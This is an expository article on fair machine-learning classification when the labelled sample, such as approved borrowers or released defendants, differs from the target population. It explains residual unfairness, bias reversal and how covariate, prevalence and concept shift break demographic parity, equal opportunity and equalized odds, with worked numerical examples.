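# Fair classification when the labelled sample does not represent the population

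## Fairness constraints, labelled samples and target populations

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies prediction rules required to treat demographic groups equally. Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use predictions to decide whom to lend to, detain, test or investigate. Researchers have developed several formal definitions of equal treatment and algorithms that satisfy them. The algorithms learn from people whose outcomes have been recorded, and those people often do not represent everyone the rule will be applied to. A bank knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and next year's rule will be applied to people like them too. A rule can therefore treat two groups equally among past borrowers and unequally among all applicants.

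### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Each loan applicant has features X (income, debts, payment history), belongs to a group A (defined by race or sex, for example) and has an outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 otherwise. A score R combines the features into one number, which is higher for applicants who seem more likely to repay. The lender accepts an applicant if R > t, where t is a threshold, and rejects them otherwise. The score and threshold together form a binary classifier, whose decision Ŷ is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

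Two rates describe how the classifier treats group a:

TPR_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

FPR_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the classifier accepts. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of would-be defaulters whom it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both, or at least never raises them. Three common fairness criteria for groups a and b are then:

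- Demographic parity, equal acceptance rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equal opportunity, equal true positive rates: TPR_a = TPR_b.
- Equalized odds, which adds equal false positive rates: TPR_a = TPR_b and FPR_a = FPR_b.

These come apart easily. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay in group a and 500 in group b, and the bank accepts 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both. Equalized odds holds exactly. But the bank accepts 650 people from group a and 500 from group b, so demographic parity fails. The general relation, which Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, put to work on changing populations, is

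acceptance rate = π_a · TPR_a + (1 − π_a) · FPR_a,

where π_a is the share of group a that would repay.

The choice of fairness criterion is disputed. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate classifier when repayment rates differ between groups. Some people still defend it, partly because it is close to disparate-impact law. It also has a practical advantage that is important here, since checking it requires only decisions and group memberships, while checking equalized odds or equal opportunity also requires outcomes.

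### Imposing a constraint

One way to get a fair classifier is to build the criterion into training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, minimise the error rate subject to a bound on the gap between groups:

minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y) over classifiers h, subject to |gap(h)| ≤ c.

Their algorithm assigns a penalty to each constraint and uses the penalties to adjust the loss for each possible decision on each training example. It then fits an ordinary classifier to the adjusted losses, raises the penalties wherever a gap remains, and repeats. The final rule picks at random among the classifiers from these rounds.

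The other way leaves training alone and adjusts the thresholds afterwards. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues set a target true positive rate and find, for each group, the threshold that exactly that share of the group's repayers clears. They choose the target with the smallest loss. One fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds requires the groups to match on both true and false positive rates, which single thresholds usually can't achieve. Hardt and colleagues therefore add randomization. The bank accepts everyone above an upper threshold, rejects everyone below a lower one, and accepts applicants in between with a fixed probability.

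Hardt and colleagues compared fairness constraints on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group and a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. The lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. A single threshold for everyone preserved 99.3%, but among applicants who would not have defaulted, black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white applicants.

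Adjusting a classifier for fairness after training can lose accuracy unnecessarily. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the one available feature does. The most accurate unconstrained classifier then ignores the feature and decides by group alone. No choice of thresholds can make this classifier both fair and more accurate than a coin toss, although a nearly perfect fair classifier exists.

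Both methods require data on real people with known decisions, groups and outcomes, because equalising true positive rates requires computing them first. Hardt and colleagues treated the joint distribution of these three variables as known and set sampling error aside.

### What a large sample guarantees

Exactly equal true positive rates in a sample are of little use. If the sample holds two repayers from one group and three from the other, the possible rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 for the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the second, so they can be equal only at 0 or 1. Even when the sample rates are equal, the population rates almost certainly differ a little. One can hope only that a small gap in the sample means a small gap in the population.

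Woodworth and colleagues proved this for equalized odds. Let Γ be the larger of the two gaps (in true and in false positive rates) in the population, and Γ_S the same quantity in a sample of n independent draws from that population. For a fixed classifier and a large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Γ − Γ_S| ≤ 2 · √( log(16/δ) / (n · p_min) ),

where p_min is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. Take a rarest combination of 5% and a confidence of 95%. With 100,000 people the bound is about 7 percentage points, and with ten million it is about 0.7. The total sample size flatters the guarantee, since only the people in the rarest cell count.

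A classifier chosen using the sample needs a stronger result, because it may fit chance patterns in the data. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for most families of classifiers, the constraint carries over to the true distribution with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples in each group, or in each group-and-outcome cell for equalized odds. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds how far replacing a single example can move the measured gap, and this bound also depends on the size of the smallest cell. For demographic parity, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives two conditions for the gap to carry over: the information that the learned classifier carries about its training data must grow more slowly than the sample, and neither group's share of the population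 may shrink toward zero.

All of these theorems assume independent draws from the population of interest. If the draws come from another distribution, such as that of approved borrowers, the theorems still hold for that distribution, and the sample gap converges to the gap among approved borrowers. The difference between that gap and the gap among all applicants does not depend on the sample size n, so more data from approved borrowers makes the bank more confident in its estimate without reducing this difference.

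Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, simulated 100,000 loan applicants and hid the outcomes of applicants an earlier policy had rejected. The error rates attainable on the remaining records differed markedly from those attainable in the full population, and with a sample that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They use the term "residual unfairness" for the gap between groups that remains in the target population after a classifier is adjusted to be fair on the labelled sample.

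The usual precaution of testing on held-out data does not help either. Agarwal and colleagues, like most people in the field, held back a random quarter of each data set for testing. If a data set contains only approved borrowers, a random quarter of it does too.

### Who enters the labelled sample

Kallus and Zhou keep the two populations apart with two indicators. Z = 1 marks a person in the labelled sample, the people whose outcomes are known and on whom the bank fits and checks its classifier. T = 1 marks a person in the target population, everyone to whom the bank will apply it. Equal opportunity in the sense that matters is then

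P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, T = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b, T = 1),

whereas the standard methods enforce the same equation with Z = 1 in place of T = 1. The chance that a person with given features and group enters the labelled sample, P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = a), is the inclusion probability.

In the fields where fairness matters most, it is usually an earlier decision that sets Z.

| Setting | Outcome to predict | Labelled sample (Z = 1) | Target population (T = 1) |
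|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Repayment | Approved applicants | All applicants |
| Bail | Return to court | Released defendants | All defendants awaiting trial |
| Child welfare | Risk to the child | Reports that a caseworker screened in | All reports to the hotline |
| Police stops | Possession of a weapon | People whom officers stopped | Residents of the city |

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so standard bail predictions, as *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* describes them, use only the conduct of defendants whom a judge released. At a child maltreatment hotline, the setting of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the outcome is observed only if a worker screens the case in. Settings also differ in what is recorded about people whose outcomes are missing. A lender normally keeps the applications it rejected,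 so their features are still available, whereas police have no record of pedestrians who were never stopped.

Selective labels are outcomes that are observed only after a particular decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the standard machine learning account of them in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as the leading example. They asked how to compare an algorithm with human judges when the judges' decisions determined which outcomes were observed, and used differences between decision-makers to partly address the problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the same difficulty in medicine to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test that would show whether a cheaper one was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes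 that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it would replace.

An extreme case shows how badly a fairness check on the labelled sample can mislead. Suppose a bank audits its current lending policy for equal opportunity using only its own borrowers. They all received loans, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group, no matter whom the bank rejected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, state this as part of a general result that zero disparity among accepted applicants does not imply zero disparity in the population.

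### Selecting people and changing them

In the cases so far, decisions have only hidden outcomes, as when a bank rejects an applicant and never learns whether they would have repaid. But decisions can also change people and their outcomes. A prediction of high disease risk can prompt early treatment that prevents the disease. Applicants who learn what a lender rewards may rearrange their finances to look better, whether or not this makes them more likely to repay. When deploying a model changes the distribution it predicts, the problem is called performative prediction.

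Both effects can operate in the same system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender that publishes a classifier, to which the population responds. The lender then observes the new features, accepts everyone above a threshold, and sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. It is still useful to distinguish the two effects because they need different remedies. A bank that lent to every applicant for a year would have no selection problem in that year's data, but it still would not know how applicants will respond to the next rule it adopts.

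### Kinds of shift, and two assumptions

Statisticians classify differences between a sample and a target population by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the mix of features changes while the outcome rate for given features, P(Y = 1 | X, A), stays the same. For example, approved borrowers may be richer than applicants overall but repay as often as applicants with the same income and payment history. In prevalence shift, the share of favourable outcomes in a group, P(Y = 1 | A), changes while the features of people with each outcome, P(X | Y, A), stay the same. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a disease that becomes more common in one group for environmental reasons; they assume that patients with the disease have the same features as before. In concept shift, P(Y = 1 | X, A) changes, as when a recession makes applicants with unchanged incomes and histories default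 more often.

Selection by earlier decisions amounts to covariate shift if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that inclusion in the labelled sample does not depend on the outcome, given the recorded features and group (Z ⊥ Y | X, A). The name is misleading, since inclusion may depend heavily on income or race, as long as it depends on nothing further that bears on repayment.

Kallus and Zhou think the assumption is appropriate where the earlier decision used only recorded information, though they grant that creditworthy applicants may drop out of the data by taking better offers elsewhere. It looks weaker for bail because, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a judge may see things that the records omit. When the assumption fails, repayment rates differ between labelled and unlabelled applicants with the same features, and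 the result can look just like concept shift, according to Ulichney and Coston (2026) in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They add that the assumption cannot be tested directly from the data. A direct test would need the missing outcomes.

The companion assumption, overlap, is that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being labelled, so that P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = a) > 0 wherever the target population has members. One can partly test this assumption with the data, and it often fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls it rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the people whom human decision-makers find easiest to turn down never appear in the sample. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe two ways of proceeding when overlap fails. One can extrapolate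 from released defendants to kinds of defendant whom no judge ever released, or assume that the judges were right about all of them. They consider assumptions of the second kind convenient but unlikely to hold.

A selection rule can satisfy missing at random but violate overlap. If a lender accepts exactly those applicants whose recorded score exceeds a cutoff, missing at random holds because the features completely determine Z, but overlap fails for everyone below the cutoff.

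### Choosing the target population

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the target population T is a choice, not just a fact about where the software will run. They also argue that a model can meet every fairness criterion on the people it is applied to without accounting for how they came to be in that population. For example, a bail model covers only people whom the police arrested, and a loan model leaves out people who were discouraged from applying.

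Police stops illustrate the choice of target population. One earlier proposal was to use a weapon-possession model as a second filter on people whom New York officers had already singled out. Among those people, a fair filter would spare innocent members of each race equally often, but it would not correct for officers singling out some races more than others. Kallus and Zhou instead took the whole city as the target, which implies that fairness is owed to every innocent resident, not only to those whom an officer already suspects. The choice between these targets can't be settled mathematically, but the wider one requires stronger assumptions. To reach the whole city from records of stops alone, Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each precinct and race, everything else in the records has the same distribution among residents as among the people stopped. This is hard to believe of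 the roughly 30 indicators of reasons for suspicion that the records include.

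## Why equal error rates in the sample become unequal in the population

Suppose a bank wants to be fair to everyone who applies for a loan, but sets thresholds that equalise true positive rates only among its past borrowers. Kallus and Zhou showed that the true positive rates among all applicants then depend on how strongly past approvals favoured high scores in each group. If past approvals favoured high scores much more strongly in one group, that group usually gets a harsher threshold and ends up with the lower true positive rate.

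### Two groups and three score bands

Groups a and b each have 100 creditworthy applicants, meaning people who would repay. In each group, 40 have low scores, 30 have middle scores and 30 have high scores. In the past, the bank approved half of group a's low scorers and all of its middle and high scorers. In group b, it approved 10% of the low scorers, half of the middle scorers and all of the high scorers.

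| Creditworthy people | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, in either group | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Past borrowers, group a | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Past borrowers, group b | 4 | 15 | 30 | 49 |

A rule that accepts middle and high scores accepts 60 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in each group, so equal opportunity holds in the population. But the bank sees only its borrowers. Among the creditworthy ones, the rule accepts 60 of 80 (75%) in group a and 45 of 49 (about 92%) in group b, so it seems to favour group b by 17 percentage points.

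To remove the apparent favouritism, the bank tightens the rule for group b until it accepts 75% of that group's creditworthy borrowers, which is 36.75 of the 49. The rule still accepts all 30 high scorers, so it accepts 6.75 of the 15 middle scorers, or 45%. A threshold inside the middle band would have this effect. But among all applicants, group b has 30 creditworthy middle scorers, twice as many as among the borrowers. The bank therefore accepts 30 + 0.45 × 30 = 43.5 of group b's 100 creditworthy applicants, while still accepting 60 of group a's. The constraint has created a gap of 16.5 points in a population that had none, and a test on held-out borrowers would not reveal it.

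The bank could instead loosen the rule for group a until it accepts 92% of that group's creditworthy borrowers. It would then have to accept about two thirds of group a's low scorers, and the gap would be even larger. If past approval rates were constant within each band, other common rates also hurt group b:

| Rate among borrowers, both groups | Rate among applicants, group a | Rate among applicants, group b | Gap in points |
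|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 11.6 |
| 61.2% | 49.0% | 30.0% | 19.0 |
| 75.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 16.5 |
| 91.8% | 86.9% | 60.0% | 26.9 |

The gap closes only when the bank accepts everybody or nobody.

### The gap as a difference between two shifts

To see what drives these numbers, take the creditworthy members of group a and compare the distribution of their scores in the labelled sample with the distribution in the target population:

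F_a^Z(t) = P(R ≤ t | Y = 1, A = a, Z = 1)

F_a^T(t) = P(R ≤ t | Y = 1, A = a, T = 1)

Each is the share of creditworthy people whom a threshold t would reject, so the true positive rate is one minus it. Kallus and Zhou define the shift for group a as

Δ_a(t) = F_a^Z(t) − F_a^T(t).

Δ_a(t) is the true positive rate in the population minus the true positive rate in the sample, at the same threshold. When Δ_a(t) is negative, the bank accepts a smaller share of creditworthy applicants than of creditworthy borrowers, so the sample overstates the rule's true positive rate in the population.

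Now let the bank choose thresholds t_a and t_b that give both groups the same true positive rate ρ in the sample. By the definition of the shift, group a's rate in the population is ρ + Δ_a(t_a), and group b's is ρ + Δ_b(t_b). Subtracting one from the other removes ρ:

population gap = Δ_a(t_a) − Δ_b(t_b).

In the example, the shift is 60 − 75 = −15 points for group a and 43.5 − 75 = −31.5 points for group b. The gap between these shifts is the 16.5 points found above, and it is the classifier's residual unfairness. A positive gap means the classifier disadvantages group b.

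The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any score and regardless of why people entered the sample. The bank can compute F_a^Z from its own borrowers, but F_a^T also depends on creditworthy people who never got a loan. If the bank knew the past approval rate in each band, it could work back from 4 low-scoring borrowers at a 10% approval rate to 40 applicants. Reweighting is based on this calculation.

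Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion with causal graphs, which are diagrams that show how variables influence each other. They proved that group error rates in the surviving records match those in the population only if the new decision is independent of the old one, given the person's outcome and group. But a new lending rule usually uses income and payment history, as the old one did, so the two decisions are unlikely to be independent. They call the result unsurprising but think designers of fairness algorithms often ignore its implications.

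They also ran published fairness algorithms on incomplete versions of two standard data sets, the Adult census records and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. With one algorithm, the difference in true positive rates on COMPAS was about 1 point in the training data and 23 points in the test data. On Adult, it was 3 points in the training data and 13 in the test data. An algorithm that equalised false positive rates did better, but its gap still grew from less than 1 point to 6 or 7 points on both data sets.

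### Who received the benefit of the doubt

The identity gives the size of the gap but not which group will lose. To determine that, Kallus and Zhou compare how far past decision-makers gave each group's creditworthy members the benefit of the doubt. A lender gives creditworthy people the benefit of the doubt by approving those with poor scores, not only those with excellent scores.

In the strong form of their condition, the sample shifts the two groups in opposite directions. Group a's creditworthy members have lower scores in the sample than in the population, and group b's have higher scores. Formally, for every threshold t,

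F_a^Z(t) ≥ F_a^T(t) and F_b^Z(t) ≤ F_b^T(t).

Statisticians call this ordering first-order stochastic dominance. It makes Δ_a at least zero everywhere and Δ_b at most zero everywhere, so Δ_a − Δ_b is never negative. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the sample therefore can't disadvantage group a. If at least one group's score distribution differs between sample and population, some such classifier disadvantages group b. If the inequalities are strict at every threshold between 0 and 1, every such classifier does, except the trivial ones that accept everybody or nobody.

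The strong condition is demanding. A lender who loses money on defaults has reason to prefer high scores in every group, so Δ is likely to be negative for both groups. Kallus and Zhou make the same point and conclude that the condition will often fail, although they think prejudice can be irrational enough to satisfy it.

Their weak form allows both groups to shift in the same direction, as long as one shifts further. It requires a range of thresholds within which every value of Δ_a exceeds every value of Δ_b:

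Δ_a(t) > Δ_b(t′) for all t and t′ in the range.

If both groups' thresholds fall in the range, the classifier disadvantages group b. The condition compares every pair of thresholds because t_a and t_b are usually different, and their values depend on the common rate the bank picks. A threshold of 0 accepts everybody and a threshold of 1 accepts nobody, in both the sample and the population, so both shifts are zero at these thresholds. The range therefore can't cover all thresholds unless the strong condition holds.

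The three-band example satisfies the weak condition because group a's shift is never worse than −15 points, while group b's stays between −31 and −32 points throughout the middle band. Kallus and Zhou also relax the condition for groups with unequal scores. If group a's creditworthy borrowers have higher scores overall than group b's, equalising the rates never gives group a the lower threshold, so the inequality needs to hold only for pairs with t ≥ t′.

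Creditworthy members of group b had to meet a strict standard to get loans in the past, so most of those on record have high scores. A moderate threshold approves nearly all of them, and the bank concludes that it is being generous to group b. It then raises the group's threshold and rejects its middle scorers. The past screen kept many of these people out of the records, so the bank underestimates how many creditworthy applicants it is turning away.

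In policing, harsh treatment adds people to the sample. Let the score be the probability that a pedestrian is innocent. If officers stop nearly everyone in group b, the innocent people they stop resemble the group's innocent members as a whole, and Δ_b is close to zero. If they stop only suspicious-looking members of group a, innocent members of that group have higher scores in the population than in the records, and Δ_a is positive. The gap again disadvantages group b. Kallus and Zhou found such gaps in New York's police stop records.

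The same reasoning applies to people with the unfavourable outcome. Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 in the two distributions gives the population gap in false positive rates. Kallus and Zhou call an unequal shift among these people "disparate suspicion". An unequal shift among either repayers or defaulters is enough to break equalized odds.

### The loan simulation

Kallus and Zhou tested the theory on the 100,000 simulated loan applicants introduced earlier. Half belong to an advantaged group a and half to an underprivileged group b. Each applicant has two features: X₁, the number of bank accounts, and X₂, the number of delinquent payments, both on a normalised scale. The features follow normal distributions with variance 1. Their means are 1 and 0 in group a and 0 and 1 in group b, so members of group b tend to have fewer accounts and more missed payments. The probability of repaying is

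σ(X₁ − X₂) in group a and σ(1.25·X₁ − X₂) in group b, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An applicant with group a's average features repays with probability 73%, and one with group b's average features with probability 27%.

The past lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, so someone with a 73% chance of repaying had a 73% chance of getting a loan. Kallus and Zhou then derived equal opportunity classifiers from the approved applicants alone. Their score was the best possible prediction of repayment from the two features.

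Every classifier with a common true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95 in the sample disadvantaged group b in the population. This range comes from the weak condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, so group b may also be disadvantaged outside it. Kallus and Zhou made a second comparison that doesn't depend on the range. For each threshold on group a, they derived the matching threshold on group b twice, once from the borrowers and once from the full population. The threshold from the borrowers was always higher.

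The simulation uses a single invented population, so the figures 0.58 and 0.95 have no wider significance. But the standard adjustment failed even under conditions that favoured the bank. The bank had an accurate score and a large sample. Outcomes were missing at random, since approval depended only on features and group, and overlap held, since everyone had some chance of approval.

The past lender in this simulation was also less prejudiced than the paper's title suggests, because two applicants with the same chance of repaying had the same chance of approval, whichever group they belonged to. The groups differed in how many of their members had features that made approval unlikely. The three-band setting reproduces this if the bank approves 10% of low scorers, 50% of middle scorers and all high scorers in both groups, and the creditworthy applicants in the low, middle and high bands number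 20, 30 and 50 in group a and 50, 30 and 20 in group b. The sample then contains 2, 15 and 50 creditworthy borrowers from group a and 5, 15 and 20 from group b. Equalising the sample rates at 75% gives population rates of 50.5% in group a and 40% in group b. A screen that treats people with the same score identically can therefore still produce residual unfairness if one group has more creditworthy people in the bands that the screen mostly filters out.

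### When little or no gap appears

The two shifts cancel if they are equal at the chosen thresholds, and both are zero if the sample preserves each group's score distribution. Kallus and Zhou prove that the sample does so when inclusion depends on group alone and outcomes are missing at random. Suppose the bank had approved a random 20% of group b's applicants, whatever their scores. Its records would contain 8 low, 6 middle and 6 high scorers among the group's creditworthy borrowers, and accepting middle and high scores would give a sample rate of 12/20 = 60%, the same as in the population. This policy would have been blatantly discriminatory, but it would have harmed the fairness check only by making group b's sample small.

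So a group's absence from the data is less of a problem than distortion in the records of those who are present. Experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) are consistent with this. Underrepresenting a disadvantaged group in the training data affected equal opportunity much less than flipping some of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. With a flip rate of just 20%, leaving the group out of the training data altogether was better than including it. However, these experiments concern wrong outcomes, whereas with selective labels the recorded outcomes may be right but the scores unrepresentative.

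In one real case, selection did little harm. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied 567,687 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They fitted a conventional model to released defendants. Among all defendants, it gave Black defendants risk scores about 2.5 points higher than white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They then corrected the model in three ways, each using only released defendants. To estimate the gap that remained among all defendants, they used differences between strict and lenient judges to make up for the missing outcomes of those who were detained. The remaining gap was between 0.2 and 0.4 points, which they regard as statistically insignificant.

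This is good evidence that selective labels don't always cause serious residual unfairness. It is weaker evidence about equal opportunity, because Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured differences in average scores, and two groups can differ little on average but more at a particular threshold. The judges had also released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. Such mild selection leaves less room for the two groups' score distributions to shift by different amounts, so the result is less reassuring for a lender who rejects most applicants.

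### When the harm goes the other way

Kallus and Zhou summarise their results as "bias in, bias out", meaning that a classifier adjusted on prejudiced data disadvantages the group that the prejudice had already hurt. This happens only if the past screen approved that group at a lower rate and also raised the scores of its creditworthy members, relative to the population, by more than it raised those of the other group's creditworthy members.

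The constraint can also harm the group that the bank favoured. If the bank approves a random 20% of group b, as in the example of random approvals, but treats group a as in the first example, approving half of the low scorers and everyone else, it favours group a. Accepting middle and high scores then gives sample rates of 75% in group a and 60% in group b, so the rule seems to disadvantage group b. To raise group b's sample rate to 75%, the bank also accepts 37.5% of group b's low scorers, and the population rates become 60% in group a and 75% in group b.

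Kallus and Zhou found a similar reversal in real credit card data. They treated existing cardholders as the whole target population and split them at the median age, about 32. When they hid the records of the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, classifiers adjusted on the remaining records disadvantaged younger people over a range of thresholds. When they instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the adjusted classifiers disadvantaged older people. Younger cardholders had lower incomes but smaller households, so their income per dependent was about the same as older cardholders'.

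The other assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, so that a score fitted to borrowers means the same thing for applicants. The identity for the gap doesn't need this assumption, but the benefit-of-the-doubt interpretation does. Rambachan and Roth (2019) dropped the assumption in *Bias In, Bias Out?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

In their model, past decision-makers see something that the records omit, such as how an applicant comes across in an interview. They approve an applicant if the chance of repaying, given everything they see, exceeds a bar, and they set a higher bar for the group they are prejudiced against. Let μ be the true repayment rate for people with certain recorded features, and let U be the amount by which an individual's chance of repaying differs from μ because of the unrecorded information. The lender approves those with μ + U above the bar, so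 the repayment rate among borrowers with these features is

μ + E[U | U ≥ bar − μ].

The second term increases as the bar for approval rises. The more prejudiced the lender is against a group, the better that group's borrowers look in the data, and the more favourable a model fitted to them will be to the group. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

For example, suppose that in both groups, 60% of applicants with certain features would repay. An interview divides them into a stronger half, who repay 80% of the time, and a weaker half, who repay 40% of the time. The lender approves everyone in group a but only the stronger half in group b. A model trained on the approved applicants' groups and features, but not their interview results, predicts repayment rates of 60% for group a and 80% for group b. With a cutoff of 70%, it accepts every such applicant from group b and none from group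 a. The prediction for group b is too high, which favours that group.

The two results are compatible because Rambachan and Roth study predictions without any fairness adjustment. In the interview example, the bank's own records would show a true positive rate of 0% for these members of group a and 100% for those of group b, and an equal opportunity constraint would narrow the difference. The identity applies again once the bank imposes a constraint, and the group that loses is the one whose creditworthy members are skewed further towards high scores in the sample.

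Bias reversal occurs only if the model predicts repayment and learns it only from people who got loans. If a bank instead trains its model to imitate past approvals, the model reproduces the prejudice, because the group held to a higher bar has fewer approvals to imitate. The same happens if the bank records every rejected applicant as a defaulter. The result can also change if the model isn't allowed to use group membership and the other features don't reveal it.

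Rambachan and Roth illustrated both outcomes with New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They removed some searches from the records to simulate officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans, and excluded the officers' stated reasons from the features. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on the remaining searches to predict contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether a search occurred placed more. In an earlier study of New York stops, Kallus and Zhou included similar recorded reasons for suspicion as features and adjusted their classifier for fairness.

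## Which shifts break which fairness criteria

A labelled sample can differ from the target population for several reasons, such as a lender screening applicants by their features. Whether a difference breaks a fairness criterion depends on which part of the distribution changes, because each criterion depends on a different part.

### What each criterion depends on

A fixed classifier uses only a person's features and group, so its acceptance rate within a group depends only on the group's distribution of features, P(X | A). Within each group, its true positive rate depends only on the distribution of features among people with the favourable outcome, P(X | Y = 1, A), and its false positive rate on the distribution among everyone else, P(X | Y = 0, A). Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, conclude that a fairness criterion met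 in one population will also be met in a new one if the distributions it depends on stay the same.

Suppose groups a and b each have 200 applicants. In each group, 100 have high scores, of whom 75 would repay, and 100 have low scores, of whom 25 would repay. The bank accepts the high scorers. In both groups, its acceptance rate is 50%, its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 25%, so all three criteria hold. Now suppose group b changes and group a does not.

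Under covariate shift, the number of high scorers in group b might fall from 100 to 60 and the number of low scorers rise to 140, while the repayment rate at each score stays the same. The acceptance rate drops to 30%. Group b now has 45 repayers with high scores and 35 with low scores, so the true positive rate is 45/80, or about 56%, and the false positive rate is 15/120, or 12.5%. All three criteria fail because the share of high scorers changes among repayers and among defaulters, as well as in the group as a whole.

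Under prevalence shift, group b's repayers might fall from 100 to 60 while 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters still score high. The error rates don't change, but the bank now accepts 45 repayers and 35 defaulters, which is 40% of the group, so demographic parity fails.

In concept shift, the scores stay the same but their relationship to repayment changes. If only 50 of group b's 100 high scorers would now repay, the bank still accepts half the group, so demographic parity holds. The true positive rate falls to 50/75, or about 67%, and the false positive rate rises to 50/125, or 40%.

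| Change in group b | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Outcome rate for given features | Fails (50% against 30%) | Fails (75% against 56%) | Fails |
| Prevalence shift | Features of people with each outcome | Fails (50% against 40%) | Holds | Holds |
| Concept shift, same mix of features | Mix of features | Holds | Fails (75% against 67%) | Fails |
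| Change in group size only | Everything within the group | Holds | Holds | Holds |

"Fails" here means that the criterion is not guaranteed to hold, though it may still hold if the groups' shifts happen to cancel out. It can be hard to identify the kind of shift from a single symptom. In the prevalence example, only 45 of group b's 80 high scorers repay, so a bank that watched only its high scorers would see the same sort of decline in repayment as under concept shift.

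### Prevalence shift and demographic parity

Asiaee and Aryan proved the results in the prevalence row for any score and any thresholds. If the features of people with each outcome stay the same within each group, so do the true and false positive rates, and a classifier that satisfied equalized odds or equal opportunity before the shift satisfies it afterwards. The gap in acceptance rates follows a closed formula:

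gap = π_a · (TPR_a − FPR_a) − π_b · (TPR_b − FPR_b) + (FPR_a − FPR_b),

where π_a and π_b are the groups' current shares of favourable outcomes. Each percentage point of change in a group's prevalence moves its acceptance rate by TPR − FPR points. In the example, a fall of 20 points times 0.5 gives the 10-point gap. A classifier that is good at separating repayers from defaulters has a large TPR − FPR, so its acceptance rates drift more than those of a poor one.

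Could a useful classifier satisfy demographic parity both before and after a shift? Setting the gap to zero at both prevalences and subtracting one equation from the other gives

(π′_a − π_a) · (TPR_a − FPR_a) = (π′_b − π_b) · (TPR_b − FPR_b),

where π′ is the new prevalence. The equation holds if the classifier is uninformative, with TPR equal to FPR in both groups. Otherwise the two prevalences have to change in exactly the right proportion. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in group a and 0.3 in group b, for instance, group b's prevalence must move exactly twice as far as group a's. Asiaee and Aryan treat these as degenerate cases and call the result an impossibility theorem.

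The theorem concerns exact parity, but a bank may be satisfied with approximate parity. If TPR − FPR is 0.5, a 2-point change in prevalence moves the acceptance rate by only 1 point. If a downturn hits both groups about equally and the classifier works about equally well in both, their acceptance rates shift by similar amounts and the gap between them changes little.

When the drift is too large to ignore, Asiaee and Aryan correct it without any outcomes from the target population. They need only its members' features and groups. The first step is to estimate the new prevalence, which one can do by solving the acceptance-rate formula backwards:

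π′ = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a bank accepts 40% of group b, and in its old data it accepted 75% of people who repaid and 25% of those who didn't. It would estimate that (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50 = 30% of the group would repay, which is the correct answer in the example. Another estimator starts with a guess at this share, computes each person's probability of repaying under that guess, uses the average as the next guess, and repeats.

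The second step updates each person's probability of the favourable outcome:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

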